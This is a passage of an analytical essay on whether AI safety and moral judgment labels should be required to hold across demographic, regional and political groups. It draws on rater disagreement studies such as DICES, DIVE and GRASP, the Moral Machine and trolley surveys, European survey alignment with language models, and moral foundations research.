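If a developer tolerates gaps of up to 10 percentage points between groups, the verdict that this reply is unsafe holds when raters are divided by gender, but not when they are divided by age or race. The verdict would also hold under a simple majority vote.

Homan and colleagues suggest that Black raters are more sensitive to the subject because of generations of racial violence. If that is right, Black raters understand the subject better than others do, and a developer who requires verdicts to hold across racial groups will discard a sound one because white raters failed to see the problem. The invariance proposal rests on the assumption that differences between groups mostly reflect prejudice particular to a group. This difference looks more like knowledge that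 one group has and others lack, and the constraint cannot distinguish that from prejudice.

This is one conversation, which the researchers picked because it illustrates disagreement well. The samples are also small. With 57 women and 47 men, the standard error of the gender gap is about 10 points, so the ratings are compatible with both no gap and a gap of 20 points.

### Crossing race with gender

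For their main analysis, Homan and colleagues combined DICES-350 with DICES-990, a companion set whose raters were in India and the United States. Together the two sets have 252 raters, 1,340 conversations and about 101,000 ratings. They fitted statistical models in which a rating depends on the conversation, the individual rater and the rater's demographic attributes. Because each rater and conversation has its own term, a single harsh rater or shocking conversation is less likely to be mistaken for a group difference.

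Race on its own made little difference when the other attributes were held fixed, except in a residual category of seven people. The model gave an 89% probability that gender made some difference, but only a 38% probability that the difference was large. But when the effect of gender was allowed to vary with race, East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than white men to rate a conversation unsafe, and South Asian women were more likely than white raters of either sex to withhold a rating of "safe". White and South Asian women reported more risks than the men of their group, while East Asian women reported fewer, so averaging over race partly cancels these differences, as in Verdict 3 of the invented example.

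Adding these interactions raised the share of variation that the demographic and other fixed terms explained only from 28.1% to 29.7%, and Homan and colleagues acknowledge that the models with and without them predict about equally well. Age had a strong effect by itself, but the paper is inconsistent about its direction. According to the results section, older raters gave fewer "safe" ratings, but according to the discussion, younger raters gave more "unsafe" ones.

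The gap between racial groups also depended on how extreme the conversation was. From benign to extreme conversations, the estimated chance of an "unsafe" rating rose 33 points among Indigenous raters (from 20% to 53%) but only 11 points among white raters. Requiring verdicts to hold across racial groups might therefore eliminate verdicts about the worst conversations first, which are the ones a developer most needs. This is weak evidence, though, because there were only ten Indigenous raters.

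### An index of how far a group stands apart

With three or four axes there are dozens of possible groups, and someone has to decide which of them are worth examining. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, propose a number for this purpose, the group association index:

index = agreement among members of the group / agreement between members and outsiders.

Both quantities correct for chance. The top one is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if raters gave their answers at random. The bottom one makes the same correction for pairs of one group member and one outsider.

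Suppose two members of a group disagree about 30% of conversations, a member and an outsider disagree about 40%, and chance would produce 50% disagreement. Chance-corrected agreement is 1 − 0.30/0.50 = 0.40 inside the group and 1 − 0.40/0.50 = 0.20 with outsiders, so the index is 0.40/0.20 = 2. An index of 1 means members agree with outsiders as much as with each other. An index below 1 means they agree with outsiders more, which suggests the group contains factions.

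A small group can get a high index by chance, so Prabhakaran and colleagues use a permutation test. They keep each rater's ratings fixed, shuffle the demographic profiles among the raters, and recompute the index for the raters who now carry the group's label. If the group's actual index is 2 and 12 of 1,000 shuffles give a higher one, the p-value is 0.012. Testing many groups produces false alarms, about one in 20 tests at the usual 5% level, so they also report which results remain significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected proportion of false alarms among significant results.

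An index clearly different from 1 shows that some verdicts would fail a test of invariance, but an index of 1 does not show that any would pass. The index is 1, apart from sampling noise, if a group and everyone else have equal approval rates on every item, but it can also be 1 when their rates differ. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of conversation. The shares of a group who call them unsafe are 80%, 20%, 50% and 50%, and the shares of outsiders who do are 80%, 20%, 90% and 10%. Two members of the group disagree 41% of the time on average, and so do a member and an outsider. Chance disagreement is 50% in both comparisons, so the index is exactly 1, although the group and the outsiders differ by 40 percentage points on two of the four kinds.

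In DICES-350, no age or gender group had an index significantly different from 1. Among racial groups, only Latino raters did, at 1.14, and that result was not significant after correction. When Prabhakaran and colleagues crossed race with gender, five groups differed significantly from 1 before correction, but only white men, at 1.26, did afterward. White women had an index of 0.75, so the index for white raters as a whole, 0.91, describes neither the men nor the women. White men chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe", compared with about twice as often in the whole pool.

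Nine of the raters were white men. The recruiters had tried to balance race against age, but the analysis crossed race with gender because some combinations of race and age were too small to test. Which group agreed most also depended on the measure. Aroyo and colleagues found that Latino raters agreed with each other most by Krippendorff's alpha, while white raters agreed most when measured by how many people chose the most popular answer.

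The useful axis also changes from one task to another. Prabhakaran and colleagues applied the index to D3, a dataset in which 4,309 people from eight world regions rated how offensive social media posts were. Age did matter there, and so did region. Raters from the region the dataset calls the Sinosphere had an index of 1.00 overall, but the index was 2.23 for those over 50 and 0.41 for those between 30 and 50. The 2.23 is a ratio of two low levels of agreement, 0.137 and 0.061, so a small change in either would change it a lot.

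### Thirty groups and a thousand images

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) applies the same index to images. Its dataset, DIVE, contains 1,000 pairs, each made up of a prompt and the image an AI model generated from it. People had submitted all of these pairs to a public challenge as unsafe. The 637 raters come from 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. Each rater judged about 50 pairs, rating on a five-point scale how harmful they found the image and how harmful they thought others would find it.

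DIVE oversamples pairs on which raters trained in safety policy had already disagreed. This makes it good for studying disagreement, but its share of contested verdicts is a poor guide to the share for images in general.

The following table compares broad groups with narrower ones inside them. An asterisk marks an index that survives correction for multiple tests.

| Collection | Broad group | Index | Narrower group | Index |
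|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | White | 0.91 | White men | 1.26* |
| DICES-350 | Asian | 0.87 | Asian women | 0.54 |
| D3 | Sinosphere | 1.00 | Sinosphere, over 50 | 2.23* |
| DIVE | Generation Z | 1.04 | Black Generation Z | 1.39* |
| DIVE | Millennial | 1.05 | Black Millennial | 1.30* |
| DIVE | Generation X | 0.97 | Black Generation X | 1.06 |
| DIVE | Generation X | 0.97 | East Asian Generation X | 0.83 |

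Only one other index in DIVE's comparison remains significant after correction, that of Black raters as a whole, at 1.12. Black Generation Z raters are the most cohesive group in the comparison, but dividing the pool by age alone would reveal almost nothing, since Generation Z raters as a whole agree with outsiders nearly as much as with each other. Splitting a group does not always produce more cohesive subgroups. For example, East Asian and Latino raters in Generation X both have an index of 0.83. No combination of age and gender was significant.

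The average scores follow the same pattern. When raters scored how harmful they themselves found an image, on a scale from 0 to 4, the means for the three age bands were 0.96, 0.96 and 0.97. The mean was 0.85 for men and 1.08 for women, and ranged from 0.77 for white raters to 1.20 for Black raters. When raters were asked how harmful others would find the image, the gap between Black and white raters roughly halved, with means of 1.35 and 1.15. A developer could therefore get verdicts that differ less across groups by asking the same people to predict what others think.

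### What each division would keep

A simulation by Rastogi and colleagues gives some idea of how many verdicts depend on the group. For each image, they drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, averaged each set, and checked whether only one side flagged the image as unsafe. They repeated this 100 times and counted the images where this happened in at least half the draws. The inferences below combine their counts with the lynching conversation, again with a tolerance of 10 points.

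| Division | Probably retained | Probably removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | the verdict on the lynching reply | 9 to 14 images of each type (biased, explicit, violent) that women flag and men do not |
| Age | most verdicts on explicit and violent images | the verdict on the lynching reply; some images that only Generation Z raters flag as biased |
| Race or ethnicity | verdicts on which ethnic groups happen to match | the verdict on the lynching reply; 24 to 28 images that Black, Latino or South Asian raters each flag as biased and others do not |

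DIVE has 450 images in the bias category, so the 24 to 28 images for each ethnic group are about 5% or 6% of them. A constraint would probably remove more, because the simulation only counts differences that push the average across a threshold, whereas any difference larger than the tolerance violates invariance. The lists for different ethnic groups may overlap, so their counts can't be added up.

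Most of the removed verdicts come from one group flagging more images than another. Women flagged most of the images that men flagged, plus others, and white raters missed 17 cases of bias that the rest of the pool caught. If a developer removes every verdict on which groups differ, the training data loses these warnings. This doesn't teach the model that the images are harmless, but a model with no training signal about an image will often treat it as acceptable.

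Dividing the ratings of a single DIVE image by race, age and gender at once is nearly impossible. Each image has about 32 usable ratings for 30 groups, so a group's opinion of an image usually rests on one person. With one rater per group, only unanimous verdicts pass. Rastogi and colleagues can compute an index for a narrow group because the index pools hundreds of images, but a developer can't use it to find which of those images the group sees differently. DICES-350 is better for single verdicts because every rater rated every conversation. Even so, if three of its nine white men call a conversation unsafe, the standard error of that 33% is about 16 percentage points.

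### Who chose the axes

The researchers who built each collection chose its demographic axes. Aroyo and colleagues say they limited the number to save recruitment time, keep the analysis simple and gain statistical power, and they call their breakdown a simplification. Those are good reasons for having few axes, but they don't explain why the researchers chose race over religion. Two years later, Rastogi and colleagues justified age, gender and ethnicity by citing DICES and the categories available on Prolific, an online platform for recruiting study participants. They used two genders because they doubted they could fill more groups evenly.

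Prolific's ethnicity categories did not exactly match the planned groups, so the researchers recruited the East Asian group from the platform's "East Asian" and "Middle Eastern" categories, and the South Asian group from "South Asian" and "Southeast Asian". A British rater from a Lebanese family and one from a Japanese family therefore both count as East Asian, and a comparison between the five ethnic groups won't show any difference between their views.

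All of DIVE's raters lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, spoke fluent English, had at least a technical or community college education and had agreed to see harmful content. The 30 groups therefore excluded people who refuse to look at such images, some perhaps for moral or religious reasons.

The crossed designs of DICES-350 and DIVE don't include religion or political ideology. The DICES survey asked about gender, sexual orientation, race, age, education, native language and disability, but not religion or politics. Yet about 14% of the DICES-350 conversations were on political topics, and raters had to say whether the chatbot took a political side. DIVE has one set of 50 images for religious bias and another for political bias, including an image made from the prompt "muslim drinking". DICES therefore can't be used to check whether devout and secular raters, or left-wing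 and right-wing ones, agree about such content.

Cost partly explains this. Crossing DIVE's 30 groups with four religious categories would give 120 groups, and making each as large as the current groups would take about 2,550 raters. At DIVE's rate of $22.50 each, payments to raters would rise from about $14,000 to $57,000. But adding a survey question about religion would have cost almost nothing. The researchers would have had unequal numbers of raters from each religion, as DICES has from each race, but they could still have tested the larger groups.

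Prabhakaran and colleagues had another reason not to explore more intersections, which was to lower the risk of p-hacking, or testing so many groupings that some look significant by luck. They also concede that the field needs better ways to tell good disagreement from bad. Their index can identify a group with distinctive views, but a developer must still decide whether to protect those views or train them away.

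### Grouping raters by what they think

A more basic objection to all these axes is that demographic attributes may be poor guides to how people judge. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested this on about 112,000 toxicity ratings of online comments by 5,002 Americans. In their baseline model, all raters shared one language model, but each had a separate final layer trained on their own ratings. They then added a layer for each demographic group and, as a control, assigned raters to groups at random.

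The demographic layers did not perform significantly better than the baseline or the random groups. For men, for example, the accuracy score (F1, out of 100) was 68.0 for the baseline, 67.7 with gender layers and 67.6 with random layers. The ecological fallacy in the title is the mistaken assumption that what is true of a group on average is true of each member.

The experiment tested only whether demographics add anything to a person's own rating record, not whether groups differ, because the baseline had already trained on roughly 17 ratings from a typical rater. Orlikowski and colleagues used gender, age, education and sexual orientation, one at a time. They did not include race, which mattered most in DICES and DIVE, and they note that single attributes may be too coarse. They expect demographics to help more when the comments are about the raters' own groups.

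*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) compared demographics with other descriptions of a rater, including a sample of the rater's past ratings and a value profile. A language model wrote the profile, a short text about the rater's apparent values, after reading those ratings. The researchers trained a second model to predict new ratings from each description and measured how much each one reduced the prediction error. Demographics usually gave a small and statistically insignificant improvement, except in a US opinion survey, where political affiliation helped a lot.

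*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* also uses the profiles to sort raters into clusters. From 100 candidate profiles, the method picks the two, four or eight that together best predict everyone's ratings, then assigns each rater to the one that fits best. On DICES-990, two clusters preserved 60% of the predictive information in the raters' past ratings, and eight did about as well as a separate profile for every person. Across the datasets, clusters predicted ratings better than the best demographic grouping of similar size. Where a demographic grouping predicted well, the clusters largely reproduced it, although they were formed without demographic data. The DICES clusters did not reproduce a demographic grouping, which suggests that the main differences among those raters lie outside the recorded demographics.

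The comparison is somewhat uneven because the clusters use a rater's earlier answers and demographic groups don't. The test ratings were new, so the result isn't circular, but it is unsurprising that past judgments predict future ones better than age does. The more telling result is that, among the demographic groupings, religiosity came closest to the clusters for hate speech and ideology came closest for the opinion survey. The crossed designs of DICES-350 and DIVE include neither.

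Later work has not settled the matter. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that political and racial attitudes correlate with toxicity judgments, but that demographics do not consistently explain differences on less socially charged tasks. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) found detectable but generally small associations between demographics, including party, and how Americans labelled election posts, with Republicans applying the hate speech label more often than others. In *Whose Values?* (2025), raters identified the values expressed in social media posts. For 8 of 19 values, raters' likelihood of seeing the value in a post differed according to whether they held it themselves, in an analysis that also included age and partisanship. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups raters by how much they agree instead of by demographics, but acknowledges that demographic clustering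 works well when the information is available.

The findings of DIVE and the value profiles paper, which share three authors, are consistent. In DIVE, a Black rater gave a higher score for personal harm than a white rater with a probability of 0.57. This difference is easy to detect with enough ratings, but it is so close to a coin toss that knowing someone's race barely helps to guess their score. The invariance test compares group averages, so a demographic division can remove verdicts even if it predicts individuals badly. Such a division also leaves most of the disagreement in place, because most of it is between people of the same race, age and gender.

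Clusters of like-minded raters have the opposite effect, because they put people who disagree into different groups. The better a grouping explains disagreement, the more contested verdicts an invariance constraint removes, so a developer who chose groups for their predictive power would get a very strict filter.

*Labels have Human Values* (2026) comes close to the extreme case. It groups labels by the values that seem to underlie them and measures how much of the disagreement about each item disappears inside the groups, from 0 for none to 1 for all. In two datasets about duties and rights, a grouping based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of basic values scored near 1, which means that people inside each group were almost unanimous. If people disagree about an item overall, one group must therefore be almost entirely in favour and another almost entirely against, so the item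 fails the invariance test. A developer who required invariance across those groups would keep little more than the verdicts that nobody disputed.

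## The Moral Machine, divided by country and region

The raters in DICES-350 and DIVE came from one or two countries, too few to check whether a verdict holds across many nations. The Moral Machine is an online game about accidents involving self-driving cars. In *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues analysed 39.61 million decisions from players in 233 countries and territories and sorted 130 of the countries into three regional groups.

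### How the game measures a preference

In each dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes fail, and the car can stay on course or swerve. Either way, one group of characters dies and another survives, and the player clicks on the outcome they prefer. Each group has one to five members from a cast of 20, which includes children, doctors, homeless people, criminals, dogs and cats.

A session consists of 13 dilemmas. One is completely random, and the other 12 test each of six factors twice: species, number of lives, age, gender, fitness and social status. The software randomises three more factors in each dilemma: which group dies if the car does nothing, whether the characters are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. There are about 26 million possible dilemmas of this kind, so players almost never see the same one twice.

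Randomisation makes it possible to measure one factor at a time. For age, Awad and colleagues took the dilemmas that set younger characters against older ones and calculated

effect of age = P(sparing the younger group) − P(sparing the older group).

The other features vary at random, so they average out. The effect of age is 0.49. Since players must spare exactly one group, the probabilities of sparing the younger and the older group add up to 1, so players spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time. The effect of staying on course rather than swerving is 0.06, or about 53% against 47%.

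Players can't say that a factor should make no difference. Someone who thinks an executive and a homeless person have an equal claim to be saved must still choose which one to save, perhaps at random. An effect near zero can therefore mean either that players are indifferent or that they are evenly split.

### What each division leaves standing

With all players pooled, the strongest preferences are for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Players also tend to spare women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people, but less strongly.

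Players could fill in an optional survey about their age, gender, education, income, politics and religion, and 492,921 did. Awad and colleagues compared contrasting groups on each attribute, such as the most and least religious quarters of respondents, or people earning under $10,000 a year and people earning over $80,000. All nine preferences had the same direction in every group. In a regression that included all six attributes, no coefficient reached 0.1. For example, men were less inclined than women to spare female characters, with a coefficient of 0.06. Awad and colleagues describe this as 0.06 percentage points, but they coded each choice as 0 or 1, so it probably means 6 percentage points.

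Awad and colleagues conclude that these differences are "not essential information for policymakers". That conclusion may be premature, because the regression pools players from every country. If religious players were more inclined than secular ones to spare the young in one country and less inclined in another, the two differences could cancel out, as they do for Verdict 3 in the invented example.

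Larger differences appear when the players are divided by region. The Western group contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern group includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern group consists of Latin American countries, France and some territories with French ties. The preferences for sparing the young and people of high status are both much weaker in the East and stronger in the South. Southern players care less than the others about sparing humans over pets, and more about sparing women and fit people.

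| Division | Preferences with the same direction in every group | Preferences of about the same strength in every group |
|---|---|---|
| Six personal attributes, one at a time | all nine | most or all, with a tolerance of about 10 points |
| Three regional groups | apparently all nine | sparing pedestrians over passengers; sparing people who cross legally |
| 130 countries | at least species, number, age, legality, status and fitness | probably none |

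If a developer kept only the preferences that are equally strong in all three regions, the model would learn two preferences, for pedestrians and for people who obey traffic signals. Neither is among the three strongest, and the model would not learn whether to save a child or a cat.

One of the two also fails when the regions are split into countries. Players in richer countries with stronger legal institutions are harder on pedestrians who cross illegally, with correlations of about 0.3. Awad and colleagues suggest that people in countries with weaker institutions are used to seeing others break rules. Each region contains countries of both kinds, so the difference largely disappears in the regional averages.

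### How 130 countries became three regions

Awad and colleagues kept the 130 countries that had at least 100 respondents and described each by its nine effects. They converted each effect to a z-score, the number of standard deviations a country lies above or below the average country. They then grouped the countries using Ward's method, which starts with each country in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the variation within clusters. The mergers form a tree, which can be cut at different heights to give any number of groups from 130 to one.

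The algorithm uses only one set of averages per country and weights all countries equally, although they had between 101 and 448,125 respondents. If 101 people each play one session, they face about 202 dilemmas that focus on age, and the standard error of the resulting effect is about 0.06. The estimates for all 130 countries range only from roughly 0.4 to 0.6, so some countries with few respondents may be in the wrong group by chance.

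Converting the effects to z-scores might also change the regions. The effect of staying on course ranges from about 0 to 0.09 across countries, while the effect of species ranges from about 0.3 to 0.7. After conversion, a difference of a few hundredths in the effect of staying on course can count as much as a far larger difference in the effect of species. Someone who thinks the preference for humans over pets matters more could reasonably skip the conversion.

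The game assigned players to countries by the location of their computer or phone. A Brazilian student in Berlin counts as German, as does a German whose parents came from Turkey. Most players were men in their twenties and thirties who had been to college. For the United States, Awad and colleagues reweighted the survey respondents to match the census on age, gender, income and education. The direction and order of the effects stayed the same, except for the small preference for pedestrians. They didn't do this for the other 129 countries, and reweighting can't correct for differences between people who play such games and people who don't.

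Differences between the site's ten language versions probably do not explain the groups. Much the same three groups emerged when the researchers used only decisions from players who had looked at the pictures without opening the written description.

Awad and colleagues also had to decide where to cut the tree. The supplement describes the three groups as the main clusters at the tree's highest level, but a tree built by merging pairs always divides into two before it divides into three. To check the result against the Inglehart-Welzel map, which sorts countries by their answers to surveys about values, they cut the tree into nine because the map has nine cultural groups. About 59% of countries belonged to the most common cultural group in their cluster, which is well above what random assignment gave, but two in five did not. One cluster contained the United States, the United Kingdom, Vietnam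 and Tunisia. Brazil was with Poland and Russia, and France was with Mongolia and Algeria.

No clustering algorithm was clearly best either. On a standard index of how compact and separate the clusters are, Ward's method did better than two other ways of merging for any number of clusters below 20, but a different algorithm, K-means, did better still. On another index, merging by average distance did best for any number of clusters below ten.

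The researchers grouped countries into regions by their moral preferences, so the regions don't provide an independent test of those preferences. A developer who requires a verdict to hold across them is asking for agreement between groups that were separated because they disagree, as with the clusters of like-minded raters in the previous section. Grouping the same countries by income or main religion would give a less demanding test for some preferences, and possibly a more demanding one for legality, which varies with national income.

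Awad and colleagues compared countries to learn how ethical preferences differ between them, as a step towards a universal machine ethics. They point out that manufacturers and policymakers need to know what the public in each country will accept, because people may refuse to buy or tolerate cars that follow rules they dislike. This is a good reason to study countries if the aim is to regulate cars, but a weaker reason to treat national differences as bias, since a manufacturer that wants to be accepted in a country should pay attention to that country's distinctive preferences.

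Pooling the results still requires deciding how much each country counts. In the supplement, Awad and colleagues discuss three ways to weight countries and call all of them justifiable and open to criticism. Weighting by number of players, which they use, favours places where the game was popular. Equal weighting gives Luxembourg as much influence as India, and weighting by population lets the most populous countries dominate.

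### The three regions in a later study

*Situational factors shape moral judgments in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Hartanto and Tiong, 2022) also reports its results for clusters named Eastern, Southern and Western. In the trolley dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five workmen unless someone brings about the death of one.

One of their comparisons tested whether personal force affects moral judgments. According to the study's supplement, participants read about a bystander who either pushes a workman off a footbridge with a pole or presses a switch that opens a trapdoor beneath him. In both versions, the man's body stops the trolley and he dies. Personal force affected judgments in all three clusters. A second experiment added dilemmas in which the death is only a side effect, to test whether force matters more when the death is the means of saving the others. The questionnaire included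 checks for carelessness, such as asking whether people were born on February 30th. The evidence for the interaction was inconclusive in the Eastern and Southern clusters, and depended on which respondents the researchers excluded.

An inconclusive result does not show that the clusters differ. A developer who drops every pattern without clear support in all three would lose the interaction because of the quality of the data, and could change that outcome by changing the rule for careless answers. Each of the three large clusters has more respondents than a single country would, but a cluster average can hide countries that show the opposite pattern. Country results are available for a simpler pattern. *Beyond Trolleyology*, an article on how psychologists study moral dilemmas, reports that people in all 45 countries of the study were more in favour of sacrificing one person by diverting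 the trolley than by pushing a man off a footbridge.

### Same order, different rates

The Moral Machine site also had a "Classic" mode with three trolley dilemmas. In Switch, a man can divert the trolley to a side track, where it will kill one worker. Loop is the same except that the side track rejoins the main one, so the worker's body is needed to stop the trolley. In Footbridge, the man can push a large man off a bridge to stop it. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed the answers of 70,000 people from countries where at least 200 people had completed all three dilemmas.

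In the average country, 81% accepted the sacrifice in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries, but the rates differed. People in the United States were much more willing to sacrifice one person than people in China or Japan were. The gap between Switch and Loop was similar in countries with large samples, whereas the gap between Loop and Footbridge varied considerably.

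Whether these judgments are invariant across nations therefore depends on whether the test requires each sacrifice to have the same acceptance rate everywhere or only requires the sacrifices to rank in the same order. A developer who requires equal rates would discard the verdict that pushing the man is acceptable, but one who requires only the same order could keep the verdict that pushing him is harder to justify than diverting the trolley. The order test is easier to pass because equal rates guarantee the same order, while rates can differ a lot between nations without changing it.

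This distinction matters for chatbots because developers train them on comparisons between answers. If most raters in every country prefer the same answer, developers could train on that comparison even if people disagree about how acceptable each answer is. But the standard reward model also learns from the size of each majority, so a developer who wanted to keep only the order of the answers would have to remove that information from the labels.

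The acceptance rates fall in the same order in every country, but not every person shares that order. The average rates imply that between 30% and 49% of people accept the sacrifice in Switch but reject it in Footbridge, and that at least 32% accept it in both. The order of the percentages reflects the first group, while many other people give the same answer in both cases.

In the trolley study, Awad and colleagues argue that such a universal order probably comes from basic cognitive processes rather than cultural norms. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025) objects that they offer no evidence for this. Even if they are right, a tendency built into human minds could still be a mistake. People who think that pushing a man with a pole is no worse than dropping him through a trapdoor would count the effect of personal force on moral judgments as a universal bias.

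In the car dilemmas, the preference for sparing people of higher status ranges from roughly 0.2 to 0.5 across the 130 countries, so it favours executives over homeless people in every country. It also has the same direction in every group of survey respondents. A developer who tests only for direction would therefore keep it as a universal moral preference. Testing for similar strength across countries would remove it, because it tends to be stronger where economic inequality is higher (a correlation of 0.41), but would also remove the preference for saving humans over pets. Neither test reliably separates preferences that look like prejudice from those that don't.

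The preference for sparing the young is also positive in every country, yet in 2017 a German ethics commission on automated driving said that cars should not distinguish between people by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues say that policymakers who side with the commission will have to explain themselves when a car kills a child, but they do not claim that the public is right and the commission wrong.

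The trolley data also cast doubt on treating the East as a single group. Asian countries differed widely in how acceptable they found each sacrifice. The United States is among the Western countries most willing to accept it, and China and Japan are among the Eastern countries least willing, so studies that compared only these countries probably exaggerated the difference between East and West. Willingness was associated with relational mobility, which is how easily people in a society can form new relationships. The correlations were between 0.56 and 0.67 across the 23 countries with data, and higher among the Asian countries, though there were only six. Grouping countries by relational mobility would therefore separate Asian countries that the label "Eastern" puts together.

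The sample has the same weakness as the car data, because participants were volunteers and about a third were young, college-educated men. The order may hold less widely among people who never visit such sites. *Beyond Trolleyology* mentions a separate study in which indigenous people from the Yalimo valley in Papua, Indonesia, were less inclined than Canadians to favour sacrifice for the greater good. An online dataset divided by country would group them with other Indonesians, if it included them at all.

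### How much variation lies between countries

National averages would describe moral opinion well if people in the same country mostly agreed, but researchers dispute how far they do. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) contrasts Fischer and Schwartz, who argued in 2011 that values vary much more within countries than between them, with Akaliyski and others, who replied in 2021 that nations are powerful cultural units whose influence exceeds that of demographic differences inside them.

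Even when the gap between nations is large, opinions can vary much more within them. Suppose 60% of people in one country and 40% in another approve of an act, and the countries are the same size. Overall approval is 50%, so if we count approval as 1 and disapproval as 0, the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each country's average differs from the overall average by 0.1, so the variance between countries is 0.1² = 0.01. Country therefore accounts for only 4% of the variation, although a verdict with a 20-point gap would fail most tests of invariance. For Verdict 2 in the invented example, with approval at 80% in one nation and 30% in the other, country still accounts for only about 25% of the variation.

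Wightman and colleagues measured how well a person's country predicts that person's agreement with a language model. They used the answers of 50,116 people to the European Social Survey of 2023 and 2024, which covered 29 European countries and Israel. The topics included personal values, trust, climate change, gender equality and the rights of gay people. The researchers asked ten language models each question 20 times and took each model's most common answer.

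For each question, a person's agreement with a model is

1 − (distance between the two answers) / (number of possible answers),

and the person's alignment score is the average over all the questions. The researchers then predicted these scores from country of residence alone, always testing the prediction on people whose scores they had not used to fit it. Country explained 7.3% of the variance in scores for Mistral Large and 27.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, with the other eight models between 15% and 22%. These figures cover only the questions that all ten models answered.

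The percentages do not measure how much of Europe's moral disagreement lies between countries. If a model answers 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, a person who answers 2 and a person who answers 8 both score about 0.73 on that question, although they disagree with each other more than either does with the model. The figures for Mistral Large and Claude Opus 4.6 also come from the same answers by the same people, so the difference between 7.3% and 27.8% must come from the models. Mistral Large often picks the middle of the scale, so agreement with it partly reflects how moderate a person's answers are.

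In the study, country alone predicted the scores about as well as, or better than, 15 other attributes combined, including age, education, income and religion. The best predictions used country and all 15 attributes, and explained between 27.8% of the variance (for DeepSeek V4; the match with the figure above is a coincidence) and 42.8% (for Claude Opus 4.7). For every model, more than half of the variation in agreement remained unexplained, even among people from the same country with similar recorded attributes.

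The gaps between countries do not seem to come from differences in their populations. Wightman and colleagues reweighted each country so that its mix of the 15 attributes resembled the whole sample's. For Claude Opus 4.6, the standard deviation of the country averages fell only from 0.0315 to 0.0294, and the changes for the other models were also small. Since religion was one of the attributes, this is some evidence that nation is not just a stand-in for religion in these data. However, the result concerns agreement with models, and the reweighting could not adjust for anything the survey did not record.

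Letting the attributes interact, for example by allowing education to matter more for women than for men, also didn't help much. In the safety ratings in the previous section, however, crossing race with gender or age revealed groups that were hidden when each attribute was considered separately. The difference may be due to the questions, the countries or the measure. A developer can't assume that intersectional groups will matter equally in every dataset.

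The importance of country also depended on the questions. When Wightman and colleagues used only 21 questions about personal values, such as whether it is important to be rich, to follow rules or to help others, country explained much less of the variance for most models, and less relative to the other attributes. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception. Wightman and colleagues suggest that the wider set of questions partly captures a country's political climate and media, and that nations are not the most prominent groups to focus on when reducing disparities over basic values. A developer who divides raters by nation because nations differ over gay adoption may therefore find that the same division separates people less well by whether they value tradition or independence.

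## Moral questionnaires divided by politics, religion and race

The Moral Machine asked players to choose who should die in an accident. Psychologists also ask people directly what they consider when deciding whether something is wrong, and one widely used questionnaire sorts these considerations into five kinds. Liberals and conservatives weigh the five differently. Requiring verdicts to hold across both groups could therefore remove whole kinds of moral consideration and leave verdicts that closely resemble what one side already believed.

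### Five foundations

Moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt developed with several colleagues, holds that people are born ready to develop five kinds of moral concern, and that cultures build on them to different degrees. The questions that measure them give an idea of what each one covers:

- Care: whether someone suffered or used violence.
- Fairness: whether someone acted unfairly or lost their rights.
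- Loyalty: whether someone betrayed their group.
- Authority: whether someone neglected the duties of their role or disrespected a legitimate authority.
- Purity: whether someone did something disgusting, unnatural or degrading.

In *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations*, Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009) explain that the theory's founders looked for concerns that appear in many cultures and already had a published evolutionary explanation. They call care and fairness individualizing foundations because these protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and purity binding foundations because these hold groups together. Nearly all earlier research had limited morality to justice, rights and welfare. Graham and colleagues note that if they had done the same, liberals would have appeared to have more moral concerns than conservatives. The choice of questions can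 therefore favour one side even before respondents are divided into groups.

*When Morality Opposes Justice* (Haidt and Graham, 2007) proposed that liberals value virtues based on care and fairness, while conservatives value those based on all five foundations. On this view, justice makes up half of the moral world for liberals but only a fifth for conservatives. Graham and colleagues tested the idea in four ways.

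1. They asked 1,613 visitors to a research website to rate, from 0 to 5, how relevant 15 considerations were to their moral decisions. They then repeated this with a slightly longer list and 2,212 people in the United States.
2. They asked the American sample how far they agreed with moral statements, for example that all children need to learn respect for authority.
3. They asked 8,193 visitors to another website how much money they would need to do things like kick a dog in the head or burn their country's flag in private. The analysis used the 6,619 who placed themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative.
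4. They counted moral words in 69 sermons from Unitarian churches, which are liberal, and 34 from Southern Baptist churches, which are conservative. Raters then read the words that differed most in context and judged whether each passage supported the foundation.

The table gives the difference between the two sides, with positive numbers where conservatives scored higher.

| Method | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | Two smallest gaps |
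|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance ratings (US sample) | −0.27 | −0.36 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.38 | loyalty, care |
| Moral statements (US sample) | −0.32 | −0.43 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.57 | care, fairness |
| Money to break a taboo | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.11 | care, fairness |
| Sermons, words in context | −1.82 | −1.77 | 0.41 | 1.08 | 0.53 | loyalty, purity |

In the rows for ratings, statements and money, a value of 0.39 means that a person one standard deviation more conservative scores 0.39 standard deviations higher, with traits such as age, gender and education held constant. The sermon row gives the raw gap between the churches in standard deviations, so its numbers can be compared with each other but not with those in the other rows.

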